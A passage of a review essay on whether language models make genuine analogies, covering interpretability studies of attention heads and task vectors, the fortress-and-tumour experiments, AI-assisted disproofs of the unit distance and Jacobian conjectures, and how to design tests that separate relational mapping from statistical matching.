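Yang and colleagues conclude that their results contradict descriptions of language models as engines of "approximate retrieval", Kambhampati's phrase. They are right about these problems, because a model that recalled stored items or matched tokens by likeness would not be expected to shift towards "ixe" when it received a signal from a problem whose answer was "ks". This behaviour belongs near the top of the ladder of methods from recall to roles, because the model represents a role separately from whatever fills it.

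But the problems make the rest of analogy-making very easy. The only relation is sameness, which baboons and crows can also match. The layout shows the mapping, since the first item in one line corresponds to the first item in the next. And the answer is always one of two tokens the model has just read. A model could have all three stages and still fail to match the atom with the solar system, which takes several connected relations and often some re-representation.

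Wessel saw the same growth in influence on letter-string puzzles such as "abc becomes abd, de becomes what?" This extends the finding a little, because the answer to such a puzzle need not appear in the question. Both she and Yang and colleagues leave open how far the mechanism extends to richer reasoning.

### How abstract the model's relations are

In 2024 Eric Todd and colleagues described function vectors, which are compact summaries of a task. They gave a model examples of a task such as naming opposites, averaged the outputs of the attention heads that mattered most, and added the result to the model's activations while the model processed a bare prompt such as "fast:". The model answered "slow", although the prompt didn't ask for an opposite.

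Yang and colleagues found that the heads behind function vectors are largely the symbolic induction heads (the two measures correlated at 0.82). Wessel tested the connection by adding a function vector for the ABA rule to prompts without examples. This raised the share of completions that followed the rule from 1 to 86 percent, but the share fell to 13 percent when she also switched off the retrieval heads. The vector could replace most of the middle stage, but the model still needed the last stage to turn a role into a token.

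Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, found that function vectors for the same relation, such as "opposite of", differed sharply between open and multiple-choice questions. The vectors therefore represent more than the relation. The researchers then searched for heads whose outputs stayed similar across formats and languages, and added up those outputs to form what they call concept vectors.

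*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compares the two kinds of vector in four models, the largest with 72 billion weights. In one test, the prompt mixed examples of opposites with examples of translation into French, then gave the word "salty". Left alone, Llama 3.1 70B tended to translate it. The researchers added vectors for "opposite" taken from three kinds of prompt:

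| Source of the vector | Token that gained most from the function vector | Token that gained most from the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | sweet | sweet |
| Open questions in French | su, the start of a French word | sweet |
| Multiple-choice questions in English | an opening bracket | sweet |

The function vector carried the relation along with the language and layout of its source, while the concept vector carried little besides the relation. So the model contains something close to an abstract idea of oppositeness. But the heads that make up concept vectors have little effect on ordinary answers. In the 2025 study, adding a concept vector to a bare prompt gave the right answer 2 percent of the time in the 70-billion-weight Llama model, against 58 percent for a function vector. In a 2026 study, none of the 20 heads that ranked highest for abstraction in that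 model were among the 20 that ranked highest for influence on the answer.

This complicates the three-stage account, because the symbolic induction heads are mostly function-vector heads and all of Yang and colleagues' ABA problems used one layout. The variables are largely independent of the tokens but may depend on the layout, whereas a person who has grasped a relation can normally use it in any layout.

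The 2025 study found no abstract vector for "next" or "previous" that stayed the same across weekdays, letters and rows of symbols. The larger Llama model still named the next or previous item in familiar lists with 98 percent accuracy, so it may have a separate way of finding the next item for each kind of list. On Lewis and Mitchell's letter puzzles, its accuracy fell from 35 percent in the ordinary alphabet to 10 percent when two letters had moved, and to zero when ten had.

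If a model lacks a representation of "next", that would explain such failures, and it would fit GPT-4's trouble with shuffled alphabets. However, the search could find only simple, linear representations, and each score is based on about 20 puzzles. The search also cannot explain how GPT-5.4 later solved nearly all such puzzles, because nobody outside OpenAI can look inside that model.

### Harder analogies

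*The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) examined three models with 7 to 14 billion weights on analogies between real things, such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to George Orwell". It excluded items where the model got the underlying facts wrong, and items the model answered correctly when given only "1984 is to". The second filter removes items the model could solve by association without using the analogy, which weaken most four-term tests.

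When the researchers blocked the flow of information from "Jane Austen" or "1984" to the end of the prompt, the model did worse. Blocking "Persuasion" made little difference, probably because the vector at "Jane Austen" already contained the relevant information about the novel. The researchers could often read the relation "author of" from the vectors at "Jane Austen" and "1984" when the model answered correctly, but much less often when it failed. The vectors contained facts about the individual items in both cases.

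Some errors had a different cause. For three relations, the researchers took items that a model had got wrong and replaced the opening pair with one from an item it had got right. This corrected 32 to 38 percent of the errors, depending on the model. For the remaining errors, they copied the vector at the end of the opening pair to the position of the word "as", which corrected 26 to 38 percent of them. In these cases the model had apparently identified the relation but not applied it to the new pair. Lee and colleagues contrast this with people, who mostly find it easy to apply a relation once they have identified it. The copying figures are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever combination of layers worked best.

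The same study also compared stories. The researchers paired a token in a source story with a token in another story when each was the other's closest match by vector similarity. In one true analogy, "water" paired with "air" and "house" with "lungs". When a model chose the right story, the source had more pairs with that story than with a look-alike. When it chose wrongly, the look-alike had more pairs in most layers. This resembles the alignment that Gentner's theory describes. But counting only mutual best matches would produce one-to-one pairs even if the model had no such rule, and the researchers did not alter the pairs to test whether the model's choice would change.

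### How training could produce analogies

All of these studies examine models after training. In *Feature Resemblance*, Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) prove how training changes a drastically simplified transformer, the network design behind today's language models. In their example, the training data contain three statements: a pika has feathers, a finch has feathers, and a pika is a bird. (A real pika is a small mammal, but the proof doesn't depend on the statements being true.) The test is whether the network predicts that a finch is a bird, which is not in the training data.

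At the start of training, the vectors for "pika" and "finch" are unrelated. Training pushes the network to answer "feathers" for both, and the easiest way to do so is to map them to nearly the same internal vector. The cosine similarity of their internal vectors approaches 1, meaning that they point in nearly the same direction. When the network then learns to answer "bird" for the pika, it also answers "bird" for the finch, because their internal vectors are nearly the same. Xu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the network's size and training, the trained network makes every such inference in the test set.

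In this setting, the network succeeds if it learns that the animals share feathers before it learns that the pika is a bird. In the reverse order, it can fit all three facts and still fail the test. In the proof, the later round of training adjusts only the last layer, so it can't bring the two vectors together. Experiments on models with up to 8 billion weights broadly matched the theory.

Two-step inference can work the same way. Suppose the data contain the facts that a leads to b and b leads to c, along with the trivial fact that b leads to b. Then a and b both lead to b, so their vectors align, and the model can infer that a leads to c.

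The theorem concerns a weaker kind of analogy than Gentner's. Having feathers is an attribute, and the inference from one feathered animal being a bird to another being a bird resembles Holyoak's case of the second mango. Xu and colleagues reply that their definition also covers relations if the things compared are pairs, such as a planet with its sun and an electron with its nucleus. But each thing in the theorem is a single token, so the proof doesn't explain how a network would build a vector for a pair.

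Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, study a task closer to the analogy between the atom and the solar system. They trained very small transformers on two families of invented items. Each pair of items within a family had a relation, and the relations in one family exactly matched those in the other. A special token meant "the counterpart of", and the network had to name counterparts that the training data left out. It could identify an item's counterpart only from the item's relations.

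The networks first memorised the facts, then learned to combine them (for example, working out from two facts about parents that Alice is Carol's grandmother), and finally learned to name the missing counterparts. This last ability never appeared when the data used only 100 different relations, presumably because too few relations make the items hard to tell apart. It also failed under settings that left the other abilities intact, and wider networks did not reliably do better.

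Once a network could solve the puzzle, the two families formed matching arrangements in its number space, and the token for "the counterpart of" acted as a fixed step from one arrangement to the other. This is the parallelogram rule again, but here the network seems to reach its answers by adding the step, whereas Liu and colleagues had shown only that good answers to word analogies fit the rule. In Gemma 2 models that read a similar puzzle as a prompt, counterparts also drew closer together in the later layers, as the probability of the right answer rose. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that most of this evidence is correlational, because they did little to alter the arrangements and test whether this changed the answers.

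The task also gave the networks a lot of help. By default each family had ten members, and the training data supplied nine of the ten counterparts. The networks could still learn without the special token, though with more difficulty, and they did worse as the researchers made the two families match less exactly. The match between an atom and a solar system is far from exact, and Rutherford was not given most of the counterparts in advance.

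## Do people and machines notice useful analogies without being told to look?

Rutherford had to think of the solar system before he could compare the atom to it. Most tests of analogy, for both people and machines, skip that step. To study whether people notice analogies unprompted, psychologists include a useful comparison case in an earlier task and then see who uses it on a later problem.

### The fortress and the tumour

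*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) used a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker, in which a patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they add up only where they meet.

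Some participants first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. Every road to it has mines that let small groups pass but would explode under a large force. The general sends small groups down all the roads, and they reach the fortress together. The two situations match like this:

| Fortress story (source) | Radiation problem (target) |
|---|---|
| fortress | tumour |
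| whole army | strong rays |
| small groups of soldiers | weak rays |
| roads | paths through the body |
| mines rule out a large force | harm to healthy tissue rules out strong rays |
| groups arrive together | rays meet at the tumour |

The match is not perfect, because the mines would blow up the army, whereas the rays would do the damage themselves. It was good enough for most people who knew that the story might help. These are the shares who gave at least part of the solution:

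| What participants received | Number of people | Found the converging rays |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| Fortress story, with a hint to use it | 47 | 76% |
| Three memorised stories, with a hint | 12 | 92% |
| The same three stories, no hint | 15 | 20% |
| Fortress story alone, memorised, no hint | 17 | 41% |

The hint in the third row was only that one of the stories might help. The two groups that memorised three stories remembered the fortress story about equally well, recalling on average 32 and 34 of its 43 statements. So the people without a hint remembered the story and could presumably have used it, but most never thought of it. Even the 20 percent may be too high, since two of the three people who succeeded gave incomplete answers and said they had not considered the stories.

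These groups were small, but Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that a hint helped. Starting on the problem before reading the story made no difference. Gick and Holyoak gave 20 people the radiation problem, then the story, then the problem again. Two solved it before the story, seven after it and six more only after a hint.

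Novick and Holyoak (1991) describe how retrieval might fail when the features of a new problem act as cues to memory. Reading about a doctor, a tumour and rays gives someone cues for hospitals, but none for a fortress.

### What brings a source to mind

Gick and Holyoak also wrote a story in which a dictator orders his general to hold a parade that the whole country can see. The general again divides his army and sends a group down each road, but he has nothing to capture and no mines to avoid. The wording of this part is almost the same as in the attack story. With a hint, 49 percent of the people who read the parade version solved the radiation problem, compared with 76 percent for the attack version. Both stories had a general, a fortress and the same manoeuvre, so the difference came from how well the general's problem matched the doctor's.

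The analogies people think of depend much more on surface resemblance, as the study of popular films showed. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that people use an earlier problem unprompted much less often when it comes from another domain and looks different. Even the look of the page may matter. Needham and Begg (1991) report that people who read two analogous stories instead of one used them on the radiation problem without a hint, but another team saw no such transfer when a new experimenter handed out the problem in a different ink and typeface.

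Scientists at work draw analogies much more readily. In the 1990s the psychologist Kevin Dunbar recorded the meetings of molecular biology laboratories and heard analogies often. Nearly all of them came from biology, often from the same organism or a related one. Scientists used the few distant ones mostly to explain an idea that somebody already had. For a biologist comparing two genes, surface similarity is a reasonable guide, because genes that look alike often work alike. Gick and Holyoak deliberately removed surface similarity from their experiment. Their result shows that people are bad at finding distant sources, but many useful analogies in science don't require a distant source.

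### Telling a model to look

In February 2025, Holyoak granted that language models could solve analogies that people gave them, but argued that they still lacked "the initial analogical spark". He meant noticing, without being prompted, that a familiar case could explain a new one in a way that advances knowledge. His example was a Roman engineer who noticed that an echo comes back from a barrier much as water waves come back from the shore, and proposed that sound travels in waves.

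The radiation problem can't test this in a language model, because textbooks have explained the solution for decades and a model can recall it. Researchers have mostly studied instead whether recalling a source helps a model when it is told to do so. In 2023, Michihiro Yasunaga and colleagues introduced analogical prompting, which tells a model to recall and solve related problems before attempting a new one. This improved the scores of the models of that time. In 2024, Chengwei Qin and colleagues found that examples on unrelated topics could help as much, and sometimes more, as long as the model solved them correctly. The improvement was therefore weak evidence that the models had drawn analogies with the problems they recalled.

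AnaloBench, another benchmark from 2024, asked models to pick the analogous stories out of a large collection, and larger models did hardly better than smaller ones. Models seem to have improved since then. In McGovern and colleagues' rankings, GPT-5.2 usually placed a matching story above a false one. All of these experiments, however, correspond to Gick and Holyoak's condition with a hint. Better evidence on spontaneous noticing comes from research problems whose solutions nobody knew.

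### The unit distance problem

Erdős, who posed the unit distance problem in 1946, conjectured that the number of pairs exactly one unit apart among N points can't grow much faster than N. After an OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, simplified the proof and commented on it in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*.

The model's construction resembles Erdős's own best one, which uses the Gaussian integers. These are the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1, and in the plane they form a square grid. Some ordinary primes split into two mirror-image factors in this system:

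5 = (2 + i)(2 − i)  and  13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i)

Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives different answers depending on the choice:

(2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i  and  (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i

Both answers are √65 from zero, because 4² + 7² = 8² + 1² = 65, and 16 grid points in total are at that distance. So every point that isn't near the edge has 16 partners at distance √65, compared with four at distance 1. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns those distances into 1. Using more primes gives more partners, though their number still grows more slowly than any fixed power of N.

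The model kept the trick of swapping factors but reversed what stays fixed and what grows:

| | Erdős's grid | The model's construction |
|---|---|---|
| Points | Gaussian integers | whole numbers of larger number systems |
| Stays fixed | the number system | the set of primes |
| Grows with N | the set of primes | the number system |
| Source of equal distances | swapping mirror-image factors | swapping mirror-image factors |

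A number in one of the larger systems has many coordinates, each a point in a plane, and the construction keeps only one of them. As an illustration, suppose that with f coordinates there are N = 100^f points, each with 2^f partners. Since 2 is about 100^0.15, each point has about N^0.15 partners, and the number of pairs grows roughly as N^1.15. The real gain is smaller; OpenAI (2026) reports that the mathematician Will Sawin has shown that an exponent of 1.014 is possible.

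The reversal resembles Copycat's best answer to the xyz puzzle, which also keeps a rule's structure while exchanging its parts. It needed infinite class field towers, which the proof uses to show that suitable number systems exist. These towers are endless sequences of number systems, each containing the one before. They come from algebraic number theory and geometers had not used them on this problem, so the decisive step did carry a method from one field into another. OpenAI writes that specialists were greatly surprised to find the towers useful for geometry in the plane.

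Alon and colleagues point out, however, that mathematicians had already used such towers to design codes and to pack spheres in spaces of many dimensions, and that other steps of the proof have precedents too. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine, criticised the model's paper for not citing this history. She said that a person who left it out would presumably have had the ideas independently, whereas the model is in some sense familiar with all of it. None of the earlier work the nine describe applied the towers to Erdős's problem.

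At least one mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, had part of the idea. He had looked for a counterexample in families of number systems whose size stayed limited, and made no progress. He had thought of letting the systems grow, but he calls this "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. Sawin explains that it also looked unpromising because, for any one number system, Erdős's method gives essentially the same count as the original grid, so nothing suggests that changing systems would help. Tsimerman's difficulty was therefore less in thinking of the source than in pursuing it. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, attributes such AI results to extraordinary patience and wide technical knowledge.

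Timothy Gowers measures the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it, which is close to what Gick and Holyoak did with their students. His first two hints for this proof are to look for a counterexample and to generalise the best known construction. A third, which Sawin suggested, is to try number systems of increasing size while keeping the primes small. Gowers thinks the full list would be fairly short. He suspects that the proof of a related conjecture, about how many different distances must occur among N points, would have needed a longer list.

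According to Gowers, the model worked without human intervention once it had the problem. Its written reasoning contains the remark "Number fields deserve a closer look" (a number field is a number system of the kind in the table). Arul Shankar, another of the nine, saw it try a vast range of ideas, mostly for counterexamples, and then work methodically once it reached the crucial one. A model's written steps do not always show accurately how it reached an answer, but the towers are in the proof, so the model must have found them somehow.

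Holyoak claimed that no AI had ever noticed a useful analogy on its own, and this case is enough to overturn that claim. The nearer source, Erdős's grid, was easy to recall because it comes up in any account of the problem. But the towers did not come with the problem, and no one pointed the model to them. One success doesn't show how often models notice such analogies, and Wood warns that the result leaves out all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

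### The Jacobian conjecture

A second famous result from 2026 is much less informative. A polynomial map moves each point of space to a new one using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space around each point. If that number is the same everywhere and not zero, the map never folds or crushes space locally. The Jacobian conjecture, which comes from a question Ott-Heinrich Keller asked in 1939, says that another polynomial map can always undo such a map.

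On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),
  y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),
  2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet F sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). F therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to three places. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with a proof-checking program.

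Anyone can check the map quickly, but finding it is hard. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao calculates that about 1,300 coefficients must all be zero for the determinant to be constant. He thinks a brute-force search is highly unlikely to find such a map.

Tao also gives an explanation that people worked out afterwards, based on multiplying polynomials. A cubic such as (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can be split into a linear factor and a quadratic factor in three ways, so multiplication sends three different pairs to the same cubic. If a pair changes very slightly, the roots hardly move, and it stays clear which root belonged to the linear factor. The map is therefore one-to-one nearby but three-to-one overall, as a counterexample requires. The map must still be cut down to three-dimensional space, and Tao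 has no fully satisfying geometric reason why that works.

Nobody has published how Fable found the map. If it started from the factoring of cubics, this would be a clear case of noticing a source. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) credits the first geometric interpretation to a comment that Andy Jiang posted a day later, also with help from AI. This shows that an AI system can help explain a result once it is known, which is easier than thinking of the explanation beforehand.

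Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, also found it "not at all clear" how Alpöge had arrived at the example. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) shows a possible route that uses no distant source. He starts from x + x²y, a simple polynomial that looks as if it might give a counterexample in two dimensions, although a known theorem rules that out. He extends it to x + x²y + x³z, makes the simplest choice at every later step, and reaches essentially the same map.

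An ordinary generalisation within algebra could therefore have been enough. But van den Essen had already seen the answer, and its third component, 2x − 3x²y − x³z, has the same form as his starting point, so we can't infer from his route what the model did. We don't know whether Fable carried a method over from somewhere else, extended a familiar example or searched in some cleverer way.

### Who chooses the problem

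Holyoak also complained that AI systems don't choose their own problems, have no motive of their own to create, and usually can't tell which of their discoveries are interesting. Both cases support his first point. Erdős and Keller posed the questions decades ago. OpenAI ran its model on a collection of Erdős problems, and Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reports that Alpöge thanked Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, for asking about the Jacobian conjecture.

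This is a fair point about creativity, but choosing a problem is separate from noticing an analogy. Gick and Holyoak's students didn't choose the radiation problem either, and the experiment still measured whether they noticed its analogy to the fortress story. The Roman engineer did both, since he found the echo puzzling before he thought of water.

The boundary is also less sharp than it looks. Erdős offered a prize for either a proof or a disproof, but he and most mathematicians believed that his conjecture was true. Gowers had thought about it a little, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. The model spent most of its effort trying to disprove it. Choosing whether to prove or disprove a conjecture is not the same as posing it, but here it was one of the steps that people had missed.

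Daniel Litt, another of the nine, says that a mathematician picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous AI results so far have come from running models through lists of problems and solving some of them. A system that works this way can find good sources for other people's questions without showing that it can tell a good question from a dull one. Gowers guesses that AI will soon become very good at asking interesting questions too, but neither of these cases tests that.

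## Which tests could tell analogy-making from statistical matching?

Either analogy or statistical matching could explain a model's correct answer. The two explanations predict different results when someone alters the problem, so an experimenter can write down what each predicts before running the test. Statistical matching needs two separate predictions, because a solver that recalls a stored answer fails on different altered problems from one that picks whatever looks most similar.

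| Test | Recall of a stored answer | Surface matching | Relational mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual variant | Large fall | Fall that grows as the words or symbols become stranger | Little fall, if the solver has the other skills the variant needs |
| Near and far sources | Depends on how famous the comparison is | Good on near sources, poor on far ones | Good on both |
| Misleading look-alike | No effect on a stored item, guessing on a new one | Chooses the look-alike and scores below chance | Usually resists it |
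| Wrong answers | The right answer to the familiar version | Something that resembles the question | Slips, or a different rule that also fits |
| Stated rule | The standard explanation, even where the change has made it false | A rule about words, colours or other features | A rule about roles, which also predicts the solver's answers to new items |
| Altering an internal state that carries a role | No orderly change | A shift towards similar items | A shift to whatever fills the new role |

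A solver that applies a learned step, like the one from "king" to "queen", falls between the last two columns. It would handle an unfamiliar source if the relation was familiar, but fail when two things swapped roles.

Each test in the table can mislead when used alone. Far sources are informative only when the pairing is new, because a model can recall a famous one such as the fortress and the tumour. A solver may be reciting the rule it states, so the rule should also predict the solver's answers to new items. The test in the last row addresses the question most directly. The experiments that copied a role from one problem into another gave the result in that row's right-hand column, but only for a very simple relation.

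The look-alike row is easy to test because a solver's wrong answer can show which method it used. Mitchell describes one case in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026). Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. A solver that expects every number in a school problem to matter would subtract five and answer 185. Researchers at Apple found that all the models they tested did substantially worse when problems contained such irrelevant details. The kiwis' size doesn't change how the quantities relate, so the drop in scores is evidence against relational mapping in those models. But some pupils would presumably subtract the five as well, and we need their scores to judge how strong that evidence is.

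### The horse that did arithmetic

In the early twentieth century, a German horse called Clever Hans answered questions about sums, clocks and playing cards by tapping his hoof. Observers suspected his trainer of passing him the answers, but Hans could perform with the trainer away, and an official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then ran further tests and found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans was watching for a slight change of expression and stopped tapping when he saw it. Pfungst made the same expression himself, even when he tried not to.

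The earlier observers' control was a good test for fraud, but they mistook Hans's success on it for proof that he could do arithmetic. It had ruled out only one way of getting the answers without arithmetic. Tests of language models carry the same risk. A new alphabet can show that a model has not memorised the puzzle without ruling out other shortcuts.

Mitchell tells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, which follows a talk she gave at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. Mitchell also published the argument in the journal AI Magazine in 2026. She proposes that people who test machines borrow their methods from researchers who study babies and animals, and gives six principles:

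1. Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in other things.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and design controls for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour.
3. Vary the test items to see whether the ability is robust and general.
4. Be curious about the mechanism behind a score.
5. Separate performance from competence, meaning what a system does on a test from what it is able to do.
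6. Analyse the failures, and accept negative results.

She thinks the second may be the most important, and that people who evaluate AI largely ignore it. Her longest example comes from research on infants. In 2007 psychologists showed babies a wooden circle struggling up a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed it up, and in another a square pushed it down. Most babies reached for the triangle, and the researchers inferred that babies prefer those who help. In 2012 another team noticed that the circle bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, the babies' preference moved with it, and when both scenes had a bounce, the babies chose the two shapes equally often. The original team's first author objected in 2015 that the new scenes made the circle's goal hard to see. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant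 preference for the helper.

That took 17 years. The argument over letter puzzles in shuffled alphabets is one of the few exchanges about AI that resemble it, because each side kept designing controls for the other's explanation.

The sixth principle also helps with the "wrong answers" row. *Embers of autoregression*, a study of GPT-4 that Mitchell cites, found that the model made more errors when the correct answer was unlikely text, even though the task was otherwise equivalent. Statistical matching predicts this, but the result doesn't show that the model had no grasp of the task, because a solver could work out the right answer and still be pulled towards a more common one as it writes.

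### Skills a test needs but does not measure

An analogy test also requires reading, remembering and answering in the right format. A solver that can make analogies may still fail because it can't meet one of these auxiliary demands.

The developmental psychologist Jean Piaget noticed that babies under about nine months don't look for a toy once someone has covered it with a cloth, and concluded that they don't understand that it still exists. Many later psychologists think the babies do know, but forget to search or can't coordinate the movements. Mitchell gives a similar case from 2024, in which Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank studied fairly small language models. The probabilities the models assigned to sentences showed that they could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but the same models did badly when asked to state a judgement.

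Researchers can control for the extra skill a puzzle requires by measuring it separately, supplying it (by letting a model run code, for example), redesigning the test so that the skill no longer matters, or reading the answer in another way, as Hu and Frank did. Each method has a drawback. A separate measurement has to cover the skill in the form the puzzle uses, and in the dispute about counting, naming the next letter was much easier for GPT-4 than judging the distance between two letters. If researchers supply the skill through a tool, the tool may also do part of the analogy.

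When a model fails an analogy test, its defenders can always blame some other skill. That explanation should count only if they name the skill beforehand, show that the model lacks it, and show that the model succeeds when given help with that skill alone.

Human results need the same checks, because people skim instructions, get bored, forget the alphabet they saw a minute ago, and differ from one sample to the next. If a new alphabet lowers people's scores because looking up letters is tiring, a model's steady score doesn't show that it is better at analogy. If people can look back at the page and take their time, a model should be allowed to reason before it answers. The comparison is cleanest when both groups get the same instructions and worked examples, and both take the separate test of the extra skill.

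### A worked design

Suppose a researcher writes 100 letter puzzles in the ordinary alphabet and 100 variants in a new one. A model solves 90 of the originals and 80 of the variants. (All the scores here are invented.)

Each score is an estimate, because another 100 puzzles of the same kind would give a slightly different result. The usual 95 percent margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where *p* is the score as a fraction and *n* the number of puzzles. Near 50 percent the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/100), or about 10 points either way. It is about 6 points at 90 percent and 8 points at 80 percent. The two errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the fall is 10 points with a margin of about 10. The true fall could be 20 points or almost nothing.

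Matching each variant to one original makes the estimate more precise, because differences in difficulty between pairs no longer add noise. If the model solves only the original in 12 pairs and only the variant in 2, the fall is still 10 points, but the margin of error shrinks to about 7.

The human group matters more. Suppose, for simplicity, that people contribute 100 answers to each set and the researcher treats all the sets as independent:

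| What people do | People's scores | Model's scores | How much further the model fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| They fall as far as the model | 90 → 80 | 90 → 80 | 0 points, give or take 14 |
| They don't fall at all | 90 → 90 | 90 → 80 | 10 points, give or take 13 |

In the first case the variant is harder, so the model's lower score is not evidence against it. In the second case the gap is within the margin of error, even though the contrast looks damning. Using four times as many puzzles and answers would halve the margin to about 6 points, and a 10-point gap would then be larger than the margin.

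The researcher still has to test any extra skill that the variants require. Suppose each variant also requires finding one letter's place in the new alphabet, and the model gets 89 percent right on a separate test of this. If a mistake in finding the letter always makes the answer wrong, and the model is otherwise as good at analogies as before, its expected score on the variants is 0.90 × 0.89 = 0.80, which accounts for the whole fall. If each variant requires finding two letters, 94 percent accuracy on each would also give a score near 80 percent. If the model found letters perfectly, the fall would need another explanation.

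The 20 wrong answers matter too, because two models with the same score can deserve different verdicts. If 15 of the wrong answers would have been right in the ordinary alphabet, the model probably used the familiar letter order. If 15 are one letter away from the right answer, it probably lost its place in the alphabet.

All these margins depend on the puzzles being independent, but 100 puzzles that a program made from one template may provide only about as much evidence as a handful of independent ones. Asking a model the same puzzle ten times shows how consistent it is, but doesn't increase the number of puzzles tested.

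### Tracing an answer to the training data

Variants of a problem test for copying indirectly. A researcher who has the training text can test for it more directly by looking for the source of an answer, removing it, retraining the model and checking whether it still gives the answer.

One answer to test is "innocence", which language models gave to "beggar is to poverty as child is to what?" A researcher could train a second model without the passages that pair "child" with "innocence". If the second model no longer gave that answer, association probably produced it in the first. The explanations in the table's columns also differ in which training documents should matter. A recalled answer should depend on the few documents that contain the puzzle, an answer from surface matching on documents that share its words, and a mapped answer on a wide range of documents that share the relation.

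The experiment is expensive, and outsiders can't run it on the leading models because companies don't release their training text. It would help most with cases like the unit distance proof, where a trace might show whether the proof's use of class field towers drew on earlier work on codes and sphere packing.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, took a related approach by changing the training data and counting discoveries. Their theory concerns monofacts, statements that appear exactly once in the training set. In a set of *N* documents with one statement each, the monofact rate is the number of monofacts divided by *N*. This rate estimates the chance that the next document will contain something new, a result that goes back to I. J. Good in 1953. If 300 of 1,000 documents contain a statement that appears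 only once, the chance is about 30 percent.

A model that matches its training data well should therefore spend about that share of its output on statements it has never met. Some will be true, and those are the discoveries. Uzunoglu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the expected share of discoveries is at most

β × (monofact rate + calibration error + a sampling term)

Here β is the highest chance that any plausible but unseen statement is true, and calibration error measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the real frequencies. With β at 0.5, a monofact rate of 0.3 and the other terms near zero, at most 15 percent of the output can be discoveries. The model's false statements also come from the plausible but unseen ones, so if one in five of these is true, the model produces four false statements for each discovery.

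The researchers then trained models from two families to propose chemical formulas with given properties, or changes to DNA that would produce a given pattern of gene regulation. The right answers dated from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Training sets with more monofacts consistently led to more discoveries, and greater variety in the training data did not explain the effect. Training repeatedly on the same data weakened the effect.

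This is good evidence against plain recall, because the answers were not in the training data. It is much weaker evidence of analogy. A model could reach a new formula by interpolation, adjusting a similar one it already knew. The experiment also changed the training data for the whole model and did not trace any individual answer.

### Models that stop in 1930

Training a model only on text from before a discovery is a more direct way to keep the answer out of its training data. In 2026 Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, suggested training a model on human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. Einstein had used an analogy between gravity and acceleration to rethink gravity. A person in a lift accelerating upwards through empty space is pressed to the floor just as a person standing on Earth is.

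*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. It was the largest attempt of its kind that the team knew of at release. The team has proposed testing the model on later inventions such as the helicopter and the photocopier, but its first experiment used Python, a programming language that appeared decades after the cutoff. The model was given a few example programs and 100 tries at each new problem. It solved only a small share, and every correct solution was a single line or a slight edit of an example.

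In the best solution, the model was given a cipher program that moves each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding program by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions, and the change resembles Copycat's exchange of "next" for "previous". But a solver that copied the example and changed one character at random could also produce the minus sign within 100 tries, so this one success is weak evidence.

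Later text also leaks in, through wrongly dated documents and modern footnotes in old books. Talkie can recall some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces a model with an earlier cutoff and a way to check for leaks, using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The researchers measured how surprising each event was to a model and tested whether the model could recall it. Surprise began to rise around each model's cutoff, as expected. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff reveals a leak. A modern model chose and scored the events, so the check is weakest for events that the modern model can't recall either.

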